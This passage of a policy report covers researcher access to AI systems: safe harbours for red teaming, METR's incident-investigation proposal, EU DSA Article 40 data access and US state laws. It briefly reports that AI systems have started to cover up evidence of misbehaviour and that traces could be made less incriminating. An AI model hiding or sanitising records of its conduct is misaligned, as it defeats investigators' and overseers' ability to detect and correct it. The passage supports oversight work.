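Researchers also need to know that developers will not punish them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, asks developers for two commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith, public-interest research from legal action if the researchers followed established practices for disclosing security vulnerabilities. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers from losing their accounts.

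The proposal for a technical safe harbour appeared six months before OpenAI began to warn users who asked o1 about its reasoning. A safe harbour could have protected the researchers among those users, but it would not have shown them the traces. It would let researchers keep the same access as other users, and would protect those who find another way to the hidden text and report it responsibly.

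A company copying a model might use the same technique as a researcher and claim to be doing research, so somebody has to judge whether the work is in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider it most important that the developer not have "sole discretion" over this, as Meta and Anthropic did under their policies at the time. An independent body could register studies in advance, with the number of queries each needs, which would make large-scale copying easier to distinguish from research. Registration takes researchers time, and the developer may learn through it what they plan to test.

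*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) extends the idea and calls for standard reports of flaws, disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The EU Code's protection for evaluators resembles part of the original proposal, but signatories choose the evaluators.

Incident investigators would get access to much more material, but only after something had gone wrong. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that existing reporting processes are insufficient for understanding incidents with agents. These processes rely largely on public information, which leaves out sensitive records such as an agent's reasoning or browsing history. The paper recommends that developers retain activity logs and other records and make them available to investigators on request.

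METR's proposal of 28 July 2026 sets out what an investigator would do with such access. According to The Decoder, researchers should be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
- read complete transcripts or use the original environments to reconstruct events;
- interview staff;
- search the training data with automated classifiers, for example to count similar incidents during training.

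For a still deeper investigation, METR suggests ablation tests, in which developers remove part of the training data and measure how the model's behaviour changes. This could be very expensive for a large model. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower investigations could establish the basic facts sooner.

METR asked companies to adopt this process, but its proposal is voluntary. The Hugging Face investigation met only some of the proposal's conditions, and the main model was no longer available. A mandatory system would therefore have to require companies to preserve models as well as records, at least until the investigation ended. The records also need protection from the agents. In a 6 October post listed in its *Updates*, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical, because AI systems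 have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

Confidentiality rules could handle secrets and dangerous material, and investigators could limit what they publish about users. Pressure on developers is harder to avoid, because a company has a motive to train models to write less incriminating traces if those traces become evidence in an official inquiry. Investigations also begin only when somebody notices an incident, so they reveal little about misconduct that the company's monitors never catch.

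### The Digital Services Act as a precedent

The EU already gives independent researchers a right to some companies' internal data. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It does not cover AI model developers as such, but it deals with a similar conflict, since a social network's internal data can show whether the service causes harm, and the company has commercial and privacy reasons for withholding it.

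To become a "vetted researcher", an applicant must:

- belong to a research organisation;
- be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work;
- be able to keep the data secure and confidential;
- show that the requested data are necessary and proportionate to the study;
- study systemic risks in the EU or the measures that companies take against them;
- promise to publish the results free of charge.

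A national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator of the country where the platform has its EU base, decides on applications. For many of the largest platforms, that country is Ireland. Researchers can also apply through their own country's coordinator, which gives an initial opinion. If the responsible coordinator approves, it sends the platform a reasoned request for the data.

The platform then has 15 days to ask for a change, but only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must propose another way of meeting the researcher's purpose, and the coordinator decides whether to accept it. The detailed rules allow for secure processing environments, in which researchers analyse data without taking away a copy.

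Article 40 has a separate provision for data that are already public on a platform. Its conditions are lighter, and researchers at non-profit bodies qualify without belonging to a university. Enforcement began with this provision. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome. In December, more than two years after X's duties began to apply, it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including failing to give researchers proper access to public data.

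Access to non-public data took even longer to begin. The EU adopted the Act in October 2022, but the detailed rules took effect only on 29 October 2025. A three-year wait for reasoning traces would be a serious drawback, since Astra was much harder to monitor than the model one generation before it.

The procedure would still give the company less control over the research than the voluntary agreements do. The researcher chooses the question, a public authority decides who qualifies, and the company has to justify any objection and offer an alternative. Under its voluntary agreements, OpenAI takes part in all of these decisions and often approves individual members of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones.

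A right to data would have to include a right to submit new tasks, because researchers who study a model often have to run it again with something altered, whereas platforms mostly hold records of past events. Developers would also invoke trade secrets far more often than platforms do, because they regard almost every raw trace as one. The regulator would therefore need technical staff who could tell a passage that reveals a training method from one that only reveals misconduct.

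### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, do not give independent auditors a right to raw traces. The California law, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, for new models, a report that includes the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, but it does not require them to use an outside auditor. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and the law protects certain employees who report serious dangers. The New York law, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports.

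One rule in California's SB 53 would be useful in any agreement on access. A developer that redacts its published safety documents must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the complete version for five years. But the rule applies only to the company's own documents, and independent researchers cannot use it to obtain the transcripts on which those documents rely.
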